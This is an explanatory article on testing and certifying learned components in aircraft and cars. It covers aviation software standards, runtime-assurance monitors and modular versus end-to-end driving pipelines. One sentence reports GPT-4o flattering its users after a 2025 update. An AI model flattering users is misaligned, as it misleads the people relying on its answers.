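A manufacturer can disconnect the scan chain after factory testing, but engineers then can't use it for maintenance and debugging. Self-test needs no visible chain, although Yang and colleagues describe it as more expensive and less thorough. Their own design prevents the real key and the scan chain from being active at the same time. During testing, a separate register supplies made-up keys. Loading the real key blocks scan access until the power has been turned off, which clears the intermediate results. They report full testability with very little extra area.

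### Software that a test can take apart

Programs also have hidden state, and they depend on things a tester cannot easily control, such as the time of day or a service run by another company. In *Designing for Testability*, a 2026 university lecture, Jonathan Bell gives the example of a program that checks whether electricity is at its cheaper night rate. If the program reads the computer's clock directly, nobody can test its 3 a.m. behaviour during the working day, but if it accepts a clock as an input, a test can supply one fixed at 3 a.m. Accepting a web service or a database as an input likewise lets a test replace it with a stand-in that returns prepared answers.

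Ports-and-adapters design, which Alistair Cockburn proposed in 2005, applies this idea to a whole program. The business rules contain no code for databases, networks or hardware. They connect to these through ports, interfaces that define what the rules need, such as the current electricity price. An adapter behind each port contains the code that the rules leave out. For a test, the developer plugs in different adapters. In Bell's example, one returns a price of $0.35 when the user's limit is $0.25, and another records the commands sent to household devices. The test then checks that the program has dimmed the light to 50% and left the refrigerator alone.

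The test is quick and repeatable, but it covers only the situations the developer thought to put into the stand-ins. If the real price service sometimes returns nothing, a test with a stand-in that always returns $0.35 won't show how the program handles that, so someone still has to test the real adapters.

Logging makes a program easier to observe if tests can read the log. Bell takes a temperature logger that only prints to the screen and improves it by having it keep its entries in a list. Assertions go further and check conditions while the program runs, for example that a withdrawal never leaves an account below its limit. Someone has to write each condition, and each check takes time to run.

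Bell says testable design requires additional interfaces and more code to connect the parts, slows the software a little, and exposes internal state that designers would prefer to hide. He thinks these drawbacks are usually worth accepting in substantial systems, especially for complicated rules and code where bugs are expensive, but not for simple code that rarely changes. This is a teacher's judgement, and the lecture includes no measurements to compare with the chip designers' percentages.

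### How strong is the software evidence?

The evidence is strongest for assertions. *A measurement framework for object-oriented software testability* (Mouchawrab, Briand and Labiche, 2005) describes a case study of contracts, which are assertions that state what must be true before and after each operation. The contracts detected a large percentage of failures, and more precise contracts detected more. Even imprecise contracts reduced the amount of code that developers had to search to find the fault.

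Metrics meant to measure testability from a program's structure have much less support. Binder's 1994 article proposed several, including the depth of a program's inheritance tree (how many layers of classes build on one another), but offered no empirical evidence that they correlate with testability. Two later case studies by Bruntink and van Deursen found that classes with more methods had more test cases and longer test code, but found no such correlation for inheritance depth. The test suites came from existing open-source projects, and nobody knew what approach their developers had used to write them.

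Even the positive result is about the amount of test code, a poor substitute for the number of faults found. A large class may have many tests because it does many things. Mouchawrab and colleagues concluded that researchers had not clearly justified the link between many of the proposed metrics and testability. They offered their own framework as hypotheses for others to test.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

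A scan test checks whether a manufactured chip matches its design. It can show that the factory wired a counter as designed, but according to NASA's guide, it cannot show that the counter was designed to overflow at the right number. Engineers need functional tests for that, and the guide notes that design tools could not generate them automatically.

The equivalent of a manufacturing defect in a trained model would be a corrupted copy, which a developer can detect by comparing the file with the original. The failures that matter, such as GPT-4o flattering its users after OpenAI's 2025 update, are present in every perfect copy.

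There is also no agreed list of faults for a learned model, so no one can calculate what share of them a test set detects. Coverage figures have limits even for chips, since 99% coverage means only that the tests detect 99% of the faults in the fault model. Lam noted in 1982 that manufacturers already found the stuck-at fault model inadequate for denser chips, in which neighbouring wires can interfere with each other. But manufacturers could study real defects and extend the list, because physical defects fall into recognizable types, such as a broken wire or two wires touching.

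The numbers inside a learned model are easier to access than to check. A developer who has the model's parameters can already read and set every one of those numbers while it runs, much as a scan chain allows on a chip. Simulating a chip's design also gives the correct value of every flip-flop. A learned model may have a correct final answer to compare against, as with arithmetic or labelled photographs, but nobody has a specification of what the numbers inside it should be.

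## What do safety-critical industries ask of learned components?

Aviation regulators approve conventional software partly by checking that all its code serves a written requirement. Nobody can make that check on a trained network, so regulators and standards bodies ask instead for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model's performance. They also restrict what a learned component may do, and the main aviation texts currently exclude it from the most critical functions.

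Existing safety methods set a high standard for learned components to meet. According to figures in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a person who took one jet flight a day at the 2022 accident rate would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

### How conventional aviation software earns approval

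US and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. Engineers first assign the software a level based on what could happen if it failed, and higher levels require more evidence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition within a decision |
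| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | Every statement, and every decision both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |

A fifth level, E, is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

The engineers then write down what the software must do and refine these requirements until they are detailed enough to program from. One requirement might be to sound a warning when the aircraft is flying low and slowly with its landing gear up. The engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, a practice called traceability. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that nobody implemented or code that no requirement calls for.

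Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran, called structural coverage. Code that never ran points to a missing test or requirement, or to code that shouldn't be there. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The landing-gear warning has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough. In the first, all three conditions hold and the warning sounds. In each of the others, only one condition is false, a different one each time, and the warning stays silent.

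### Which steps fail for a trained network

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), by engineers from three aerospace companies, describes the problems with certifying machine learning for aircraft. The first is writing the requirements. An engineer can require a runway detector to find the runway in a given share of images, but can't write detailed requirements for which patterns of pixels make a runway. Training examples take the place of those detailed requirements, and they are always incomplete.

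Traceability also fails, because a network's individual parameters have no meaning that a person can read. A reviewer therefore can't link any of them to a requirement or identify one that serves no purpose.

Structural coverage can still be measured, but testers no longer learn much from it. Every input exercises all of a network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. One photograph of a runway could satisfy the coverage rule while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles others.

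Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft, which can subtly change its behaviour. DO-178C can still govern the program that carries out the network's arithmetic, but even if that program has no bugs, the network can misidentify a road as a runway.

### What aviation regulators ask for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on inputs that were not in its training data. One objective is to quantify a limit on how far performance could fall on new data. Others cover the quality of the data, the model's response to small disturbances, and any change in its behaviour when it runs on the aircraft's computer.

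EASA's 2024 concept paper presents these objectives as early, non-binding guidance. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent. The comment period closed in August.

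Formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, which contains general standards for trustworthy AI, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

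The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace asked it to accept a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The tool only advises the pilot, so it falls under level D. Collins documented the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet its existing rules. The project was also an easy first case because the existing algorithm could serve as a test oracle, supplying the right answer for any input, whereas a runway detector has no such oracle.

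An international committee is also writing a shared standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was planned for June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

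EASA needs the standard in time to support its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA would have applicants set requirements for the finished model's properties, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Because of this disagreement, a manufacturer may have to pay to certify the same component twice.

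### Safety arguments for cars

Carmakers already have two relevant standards. ISO 26262 deals with harm from faults, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as a camera facing low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, data management, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must eventually convert into another type of standard or withdraw.

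UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products more widely, and its third edition in 2023 added self-driving trucks. It requires the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. For example, a claim that the car yields to pedestrians at night might rest on track tests, an analysis of the sensors and records from the road. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. The developer can therefore choose almost any design, but an assessor has to judge whether the argument is sound.

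### How the requirements limit a design

Regulators want developers to declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) quotes the SAE J3016 definition for cars, which includes limits on geography, time of day, environment and type of road. A car approved only for motorways in daylight and good weather is easier to test because its testers can leave out snow, darkness and city junctions, but it can't be used in any of those conditions.

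Even a narrow domain contains more situations than anyone can test. Suppose engineers describe each road scene by ten features, such as weather and lighting, each with three possible values. That makes 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations. Testers can instead cover every pair of values, such as rain with darkness. There are 45 pairs of features with nine combinations each, which makes 405 pairs of values to cover, and a single scene covers 45 of them. Sahu and Carlan use a measure of this kind to find gaps in a test set. However, a test set that covers every pair may still miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and a worn road sign are all present.

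Aviation authorities also want developers to freeze the model before it enters service. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which adapt in use, and its first approvals will cover only learned systems. Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA takes the same position. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and release it through a controlled update.

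Freezing a model keeps test results valid for longer, because the model in service is the one that was tested. But a frozen model also keeps making the same mistakes until someone collects new data, retrains it, tests it again and gets the change accepted. The National Academies argue that systems in changing surroundings need this cycle, because they will encounter vehicles and objects that did not exist when they were trained. Even if the model stays the same, EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which evidence still holds after any change to the computer that runs it.

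The data requirements mostly take labour to meet. Developers have to show that their data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the whole domain, and keep records that link each version of the model to the data behind it. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data, so that gaps in the training set are not repeated in the test set. They also recommend setting different accuracy targets for different scenarios, because ordinary training minimizes the average error, which can reduce accuracy in rare situations to improve it in common ones. A developer who needs high accuracy when a child runs into the road has to gather many more examples of that situation than its frequency would justify.

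The limit on criticality most restricts what a learned component can do. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will go no higher than level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at level A or B. EASA also gives no automatic credit for placing a network inside a larger system. A network in a level B function has to meet level B, and there is no agreed way for it to do so. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that share decisions with people before 2035, or systems that people cannot override before 2050.

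The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must keep sole authority over decisions, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The second requirement would rule out most large neural networks, however well they perform in tests.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Another approach is to leave the learned component unchanged and guard it. Runtime assurance pairs a complex component with a simpler, well-tested monitor that can override it and switch to a safe fallback. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a backup that used control laws from the older 747.

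A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how the parts work together. The complex controller is a learned driving system, and the fallback is a simple program that brakes in a straight line. Several times a second, the system repeats the same steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor reads the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle.
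3. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still stop the car if the learned controller kept control until the next check.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the learned controller's action. If not, the switch hands control to the fallback.

For a car at speed v with a maximum braking rate b, the stopping distance is v<sup>2</sup>/2b. The car also travels a distance vT before the brakes respond, where T is the time to the next check plus the delay in the brakes. If the car's speed stays constant during that time, the switch must act when the distance to the obstacle, d, satisfies

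d ≤ vT + v<sup>2</sup>/2b

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 37 metres to stop. It covers 4 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking. The monitor has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable, so it checks whether the fallback can still guarantee a recovery.

The switch also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returned control as soon as the distance rose above 37 metres, the two controllers might take over from each other many times a second. Designers therefore require a wider margin for returning control than for handing it over.

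ASTM F3269 turned this arrangement into an industry standard. The first version, in 2017, covered drones with complex functions, and a 2021 revision widened it to aircraft in general. It adds an input manager, which checks the data before the monitor uses them. It also allows several recovery functions, so a drone might hover after one kind of problem and land after another.

For a tester, the main benefit is that the safety argument no longer depends on every output of the learned controller. If the monitor, switch and fallback work, and the formula describes the car correctly, the car will stop in time whatever the controller proposes. These three components are small enough to specify, trace and test in the conventional way. Regulators have not yet decided how much credit to give this design. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods EASA is still exploring.

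The approach also requires a fallback that can keep the system safe from any state the complex controller has put it in. A car's fallback can usually just stop the car, but an aircraft's has to keep it flying, which may take much of the sophistication that the designers wanted to keep out of the fallback.

### The cost of needless interventions

A monitor's handover distance has to allow for uncertainty about road conditions and sensor readings. Suppose the designers assume braking at only 4 metres per second squared, because the road may be wet, and allow for a 5-metre error in the distance reading. The handover distance becomes 4 + 50 + 5, or 59 metres. On a dry road with an accurate sensor, the fallback now takes over 22 metres, or about one second, earlier than necessary. It overrides even a learned controller that would have braked smoothly at 50 metres. In city traffic, where gaps of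 less than 59 metres are common, the car would have to drive more slowly to keep the fallback from taking over.

False alarms are a further drawback. If a monitor makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly reports danger once in 100,000 checks, it will intervene needlessly about once every 2.8 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there will be 360 needless interventions for each necessary one. Needless interventions could themselves cause harm. For example, a car that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind.

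The designers could require two alarms in a row, which would add a delay of a tenth of a second, or 2 metres of travel. This would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one camera image will probably look like one in the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

The US Air Force faced this trade-off with a system that pulls an F-16 fighter away from the ground if the pilot does not react. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would distrust a system that kept interrupting them. The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until very late to act. It can wait that long because it uses the aircraft's position and a stored terrain map, so it does not have to recognize anything in a camera image.

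### What if the monitor has to see?

The braking rule is simple, but it needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same learned vision system that guides the car, the monitor will miss any pedestrian that system misses, and the rule won't trigger braking even though it is working correctly. A separate sensor for the monitor, such as radar, would help, although heavy rain may still affect both sensors. Shared causes of failure like this weaken any pair of safety channels.

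The National Academies raise this objection about the operational design domain. In their example, a car may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can establish which road the car is on, but recognizing fog may take a learned vision system, which will make errors. Developers can train a detector on examples from just outside the domain and choose how sensitive to make it. If it is sensitive enough to catch nearly every departure from the domain, it will often stop the car from driving in acceptable conditions. Lowering the sensitivity keeps the car available but sometimes lets it drive into fog.

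Unfamiliar objects are harder still. A network learns only the features that its training task requires. One network that was supposed to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in features that the network ignores, the detector will not flag it as new. Developers can leave some kinds of object out of training and test whether the detector flags them. But this gives a reliable error rate only if the new objects encountered in use resemble the ones left out, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check that beforehand.

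In 2025 the National Academies concluded that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they depend on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They found that methods for proving properties of networks worked only on models far smaller than those used for perception, and that language models were not yet ready for safety-critical use. They called for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with safety engineering, and listed ten research gaps, including the lack of ways to evaluate a whole system in its real surroundings instead of a model alone.

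In the meantime, they recommend designing the rest of the system to allow for perception errors. Each learned component should report how uncertain it is, and one that reports 99% confidence should be right 99% of the time. A car that can't identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and, at night, brighten its headlights until it can. If the object looks new and able to move, the car should leave a wide margin around it. The car loses some speed whenever it is unsure, including the many times when the object turns out to be harmless.

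## What does splitting a system into modules buy, and what does it cost?

Dividing a driving system into separate stages makes it easier to test, because testers can check each stage alone and trace a crash to the stage that caused it. But each stage discards information that a later one could use, early mistakes carry through to the end, and a stage can do well on its own test without helping the car drive well. The loss in driving ability varies with the design, and in one controlled comparison a hand-written planner drove better than the learned planner it replaced.

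### What a tester can check in a pipeline

Most developers of driverless cars have divided the task into a pipeline. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes five stages, and a tester can check the output of each one.

| Stage | What it passes on | How a tester can check it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images, radar and laser readings | Compare the readings with objects at known distances |
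| Perception | A list of objects with positions and speeds, and a map of the lanes | Compare the list with labels that people gave the same images |
| Prediction | A forecast path for each moving object | Compare the forecast with where the object went |
| Planning | A path for the car, as a series of timed points | Supply an invented scene and check the path for collisions |
| Control | Steering, throttle and braking commands | Supply a known path and measure how far the car strays from it |

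Each of these outputs is an intermediate representation, an explicit result that one stage passes to the next. The planner is especially easy to control because a tester can type in its input. To find out what the car does when a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the tester can add a child to the list of objects instead of filming one or producing a convincing fake video.

Fixed interfaces also help with maintenance. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), developers can check and upgrade one module without rechecking the whole system, as long as that module meets its specification. But a learned perception module has no complete specification.

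Many testers use these module boundaries. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems, 80 of whom worked on modular designs. Three quarters of those 80 tested individual modules, most often perception and planning. The researchers found respondents through personal contacts and GitHub, so these figures do not measure how common each design is on the road.

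### What the tester loses in an end-to-end system

An end-to-end system is one learned model that maps raw input to action. In an interview with the journalist Junko Yoshida for *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman describes it as pixels going into one big piece of machine learning and steering coming out. An early example is ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder, with only 29 artificial neurons between its inputs and outputs.

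Without module boundaries, a tester who wants to add a child to the scene has to produce realistic sensor data. If the car then hits the child, the tester has no object list to show whether the model missed the child, misjudged the child's path or planned badly. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) argue in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such errors are hard to trace because there are no intermediate outputs. None of the end-to-end testers in Liao and colleagues' survey reported white-box testing, which requires full access to a system's internals. Half reported partial white-box testing, which may include reading signals from the network's middle layers.

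The same survey found disagreement about which design is simpler. Researchers and algorithm developers tended to choose end-to-end systems, which have fewer connections to maintain. People who put systems on the road said these systems may be more complex in practice because they are harder to debug and to check against regulations.

Many research systems now combine the two designs. UniAD, published in 2023, has separate modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, but they are trained together. The modules pass each other learned features, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and they also produce object lists and maps that people can read.

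### Three costs of dividing the work

The first drawback is that information gets lost between modules. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. A box labelled "pedestrian" does not show that the person is looking at a phone or has one foot off the kerb.

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss by changing the inputs to a planner derived from UniAD. With learned features from the forecasting module, the planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.54 metres over the next three seconds, and the collision rate was 0.14%. With only the boxes, the average difference was 1.10 metres and the collision rate was 0.97%. Replacing learned map features with a finished road map similarly raised the difference from 0.58 to 1.59 metres. These were open-loop tests, which compare plans with a recording of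 a human driver. No car followed the plans, so a bad plan never led to a worse situation.

The second cost is that errors compound. Suppose that each of five stages is right 99% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that any one error spoils the result. The whole system is then right

0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.951

or about 95% of the time, so it fails about five times as often as any single stage. To reach 99% overall, each stage would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

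Real pipelines can do better than this. If all five stages fail on the same inputs, such as foggy scenes, the system is still right 99% of the time. Some errors also have no effect, since a car that misses a cyclist in one camera frame may find the cyclist in the next. But later stages have limited ability to correct errors from earlier ones. *PlanT* (2022) describes this as a well-known limitation of modular systems, and its planner performed below its best with an off-the-shelf perception module not tuned for it.

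The third drawback is that each stage is trained for its own goal. If a developer trains a detector to find as many objects as possible, missing a car parked behind the vehicle counts as much as missing one in front. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), gives joint training as the main advantage of end-to-end systems. Joint training adjusts every earlier stage in response to errors in the final path, so perception improves where it matters for planning. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) adds that passing rich learned features between modules preserves detail about the scene and limits the build-up of errors.

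But a narrower interface does not always make driving worse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) names the same three costs but also reports that compressing what perception passes to the planner made driving substantially more robust. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what it encountered next.

Splitting a system into modules can also make it faster. The planner in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from a random path and refines it in several steps. As a single block, it analyzed the scene again at every step, and even its fastest setting took over 119 milliseconds. After the researchers split it into parts, it analyzed the scene once and reused the result, and every setting they tried finished within the 100 milliseconds available.

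### Swapping one planner for another

The effect of modularity is hard to isolate by comparing two complete driving systems, because they usually also differ in sensors, training data and size. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, avoided this problem by keeping UniAD's perception and forecasting fixed and replacing only its learned planner with each of sixteen planners built from textbook methods. All sixteen received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, and returned six points to the same controller.

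A tester can read every rule in the best of the sixteen. It first searches for a physically drivable path around stationary obstacles. Then it adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds, comparing the car's position at each moment with the forecast position of every other vehicle.

Look ran the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as realistic images and adds other cars. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a rating for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. The size of this difference depended on what the added cars were doing.

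| Added car | UniAD's learned planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several kinds | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

Nine of the sixteen planners beat UniAD's. Choosing the best of sixteen after seeing the results somewhat overstates the winner's gain, but a second planner gained 9.0 points, and the standard error of each gain was only about 1.4. Look had not tuned any of the planners on this simulator. More cautious driving does not explain the result either, because the gain was largest in scenarios where both planners drove at about the same speed.

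Because both planners used the same perception system, Look could also identify the cause of some collisions. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner finished the route, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning was responsible. Even this partial diagnosis requires a model with readable outputs.

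The textbook planner's relative loss against UniAD's is −0.31, which is a gain. But a better learned system, WA-JEPA, came out in 2026 and scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Against WA-JEPA, the relative loss is 0.07, though this comparison no longer isolates the planner because WA-JEPA also has different perception. HUGSIM has limits too. It adds only cars, and its lack of a penalty for driving in the oncoming lane favors a planner that swerves around obstacles.

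### How simulated traffic affects the ranking

Hand-written planners have also done well on nuPlan, a benchmark that gives every planner accurate object positions and a detailed map. It therefore compares rules with learning inside the planner, without the noisy perception of a real pipeline. *Mosaic* (2026) explains that violating a critical safety condition sets a scenario's score to zero, while progress, comfort and other factors contribute to a weighted average.

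Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) introduced the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It proposes several paths along the lane, simulates each and picks the one with the best score. Although it cannot change lanes, it scored 92.8 on the standard test set, while the learned Diffusion-Planner scored 89.9, according to figures that Look collected. Adding a rule-based refinement step to the Diffusion-Planner raised its score to 94.3, above either approach alone. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a newer rule-based planner significantly outperforms PDM-Closed.

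These scores may not carry over to real roads, for two reasons. First, PDM-Closed picks its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula, as Look points out. Second, the simulated traffic follows a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, warns that this may unfairly favor planners with similar rules.

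*nuPlan-R* (2025) tested that suspicion by replacing the rule-based traffic with a model trained on recorded driving, and the order reversed on a set of difficult scenarios.

| Driver | Score with rule-based traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Recording of the human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The human recording scored 17 points higher in the new traffic with the same driving, which suggests that the original traffic reacted unrealistically. The new traffic may instead favor the Diffusion-Planner, because the traffic model uses the same kind of learning. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, 90.62 to 88.46. Rules seem to work well in ordinary traffic and less well where other drivers negotiate for space.

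### Does the planner use the output that people can read?

A readable object list helps a tester only if the planner acts on it. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh et al., 2024) placed a stationary obstacle in the path of the driving system UniAD in a simulator. UniAD's perception detected such obstacles 97–98% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 metres. The path from its learned planner still led to a crash in 87.8% of runs, a failure that a tester would have missed by checking only the object list.

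Ljungbergh and colleagues then gave the same object list to a simple rule that braked whenever something lay within two seconds' travel straight ahead. It crashed in 9.6% of runs, but in the tests where another car approached head-on or from the side, it crashed every time. UniAD's planner crashed in 98.4% of the head-on runs and avoided about a fifth of the side collisions.

Other studies have tested the connection by removing it. *MAP* (2025) switched off the outputs of several perception modules in an existing end-to-end system, and the planned path became only slightly worse. *MAP* suggests that the planner may never have used them effectively. Weng and colleagues designed PARA-Drive so that the planner does not need these outputs. Every module reads the same shared features, and the car can turn off mapping and forecasting while it drives, which makes the system 2.77 times as fast as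 UniAD. The extra modules still help during training, where removing any of them made the plans worse. But the map on the screen is a by-product of the shared features, and turning it off while driving would not change the plan.

Written explanations can have the same weakness. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a driving system with a language model that reasons about the scene. The user can detach the language model without affecting how the car drives, because a smaller module gives the planner a learned substitute. Training the planner on the language model's own reasoning features made the car drive worse. A sensible explanation from such a system is therefore weak evidence about why the car turned.

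A tester can check directly whether the planner depends on the intermediate output by deleting a pedestrian from it and seeing whether the path changes. In a strict pipeline, the path has to change if the pedestrian affected it, because the planner has no other source of information. The narrow interface provides this guarantee, but it also doubled the planning error in Weng and colleagues' experiment.

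Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried to make a network's internal features easier to interpret by adding a training penalty that pushes them to concentrate on different parts of the camera image. A person can then see which regions influenced a command. In the CARLA driving simulator, their model committed fewer traffic violations than leading rivals. However, seeing that the network responded to a region containing a cyclist does not establish that it recognized the cyclist.

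### Modules that pass alone and fail together

Modules can all meet their specifications and still cause a crash. Suppose the specifications allow perception to misplace a parked van by 0.3 metres, the map to misplace the lane by 0.3 metres, and the controller to stray from the path by 0.3 metres. A planner that leaves a gap of 0.8 metres is safe against any two of these errors. If all three occur in the same direction, they add up to 0.9 metres and the car scrapes the van, even though every module's test report is correct.

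UniAD, for example, follows its learned planner with a separate optimizer that pushes the points of the proposed path away from places where the system expects other vehicles. In the stationary-obstacle test, the optimizer cut the crash rate from 87.8% to 34.8%. But it moves each point without considering the path as a whole, and it does not fully account for the car's width. Ljungbergh and colleagues saw it cause glancing collisions, and in some runs it pushed the points to the wrong side of an obstacle, so the car steered into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

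Weng and colleagues tested the same optimizer on recordings of ordinary driving and reached the opposite conclusion. Removing it made the plans more accurate and reduced the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. In ordinary traffic, it mostly added zigzags to paths that were already safe. Whether it is a good component depends on how often the car will meet something dangerous, so testing the optimizer alone can't show whether it belongs in the system.

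Ullrich and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which a good forecast of another driver depends on what one's own car will do, and a good plan depends on the forecast. When two cars approach a narrow bridge, for example, the prediction module may predict that the other car will wait because the plan is to go first, while the planner goes first because the forecast shows the other car waiting. Every value the modules exchange is permissible, but the decision is based only on the modules' assumptions about each other. They argue that checking modules separately is of limited use when the modules depend on each other in both directions.

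Look's results show a simpler kind of dependence. His planner relies on UniAD's forecasts, and it gained nothing in scenarios where another car turns towards the test car because those forecasts don't include the turn. It also left the route more often at junctions because UniAD's road outlines often omitted the branch it needed, which better planner rules could not fix.

Module tests therefore supplement whole-system tests but cannot replace them. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 90% of those who tested complete modular systems used black-box tests, which involve only inputs and outputs. For whole-system testing, then, a modular system gives testers little advantage over an end-to-end one.

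### The case for end-to-end driving

Tesla once had a modular system and gave it up. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has acknowledged that the modular version was much easier to debug. His main objection is that nobody can write human values as code. For example, when a van blocks half of a narrow street, passing it means weighing the passengers' time against the discomfort of a sharp turn and the risk to someone coming the other way, and people make this trade-off differently depending on the speed and the street. Elluswamy argues that a network can learn these judgements from examples more easily than a programmer can state them.

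He also considers the boundary between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined, in a statement reproduced by the blogger qwagrox in *Introduction*. Weng and colleagues' measurements support him, since a planner given only boxes did much worse. The simulator scores are a poor test of his argument about values, because the criteria for HUGSIM and nuPlan are already written as formulas, which a hand-written planner can target.

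Wayve, a London company, argues that a single learned model can adapt to new cities more easily than a modular system. Developers of a modular system have to choose the features and write the rules by hand, and those rules might need revision in a new city. The doctoral thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) recounts that Wayve first trained a network to follow a lane on quiet country roads, and a year later extended the approach to city streets by imitating human drivers. Wayve's cars now carry Uber passengers in London, IoT Insider reports, but a licensed driver supervises on board, so the service does not yet show how safely the system drives alone.

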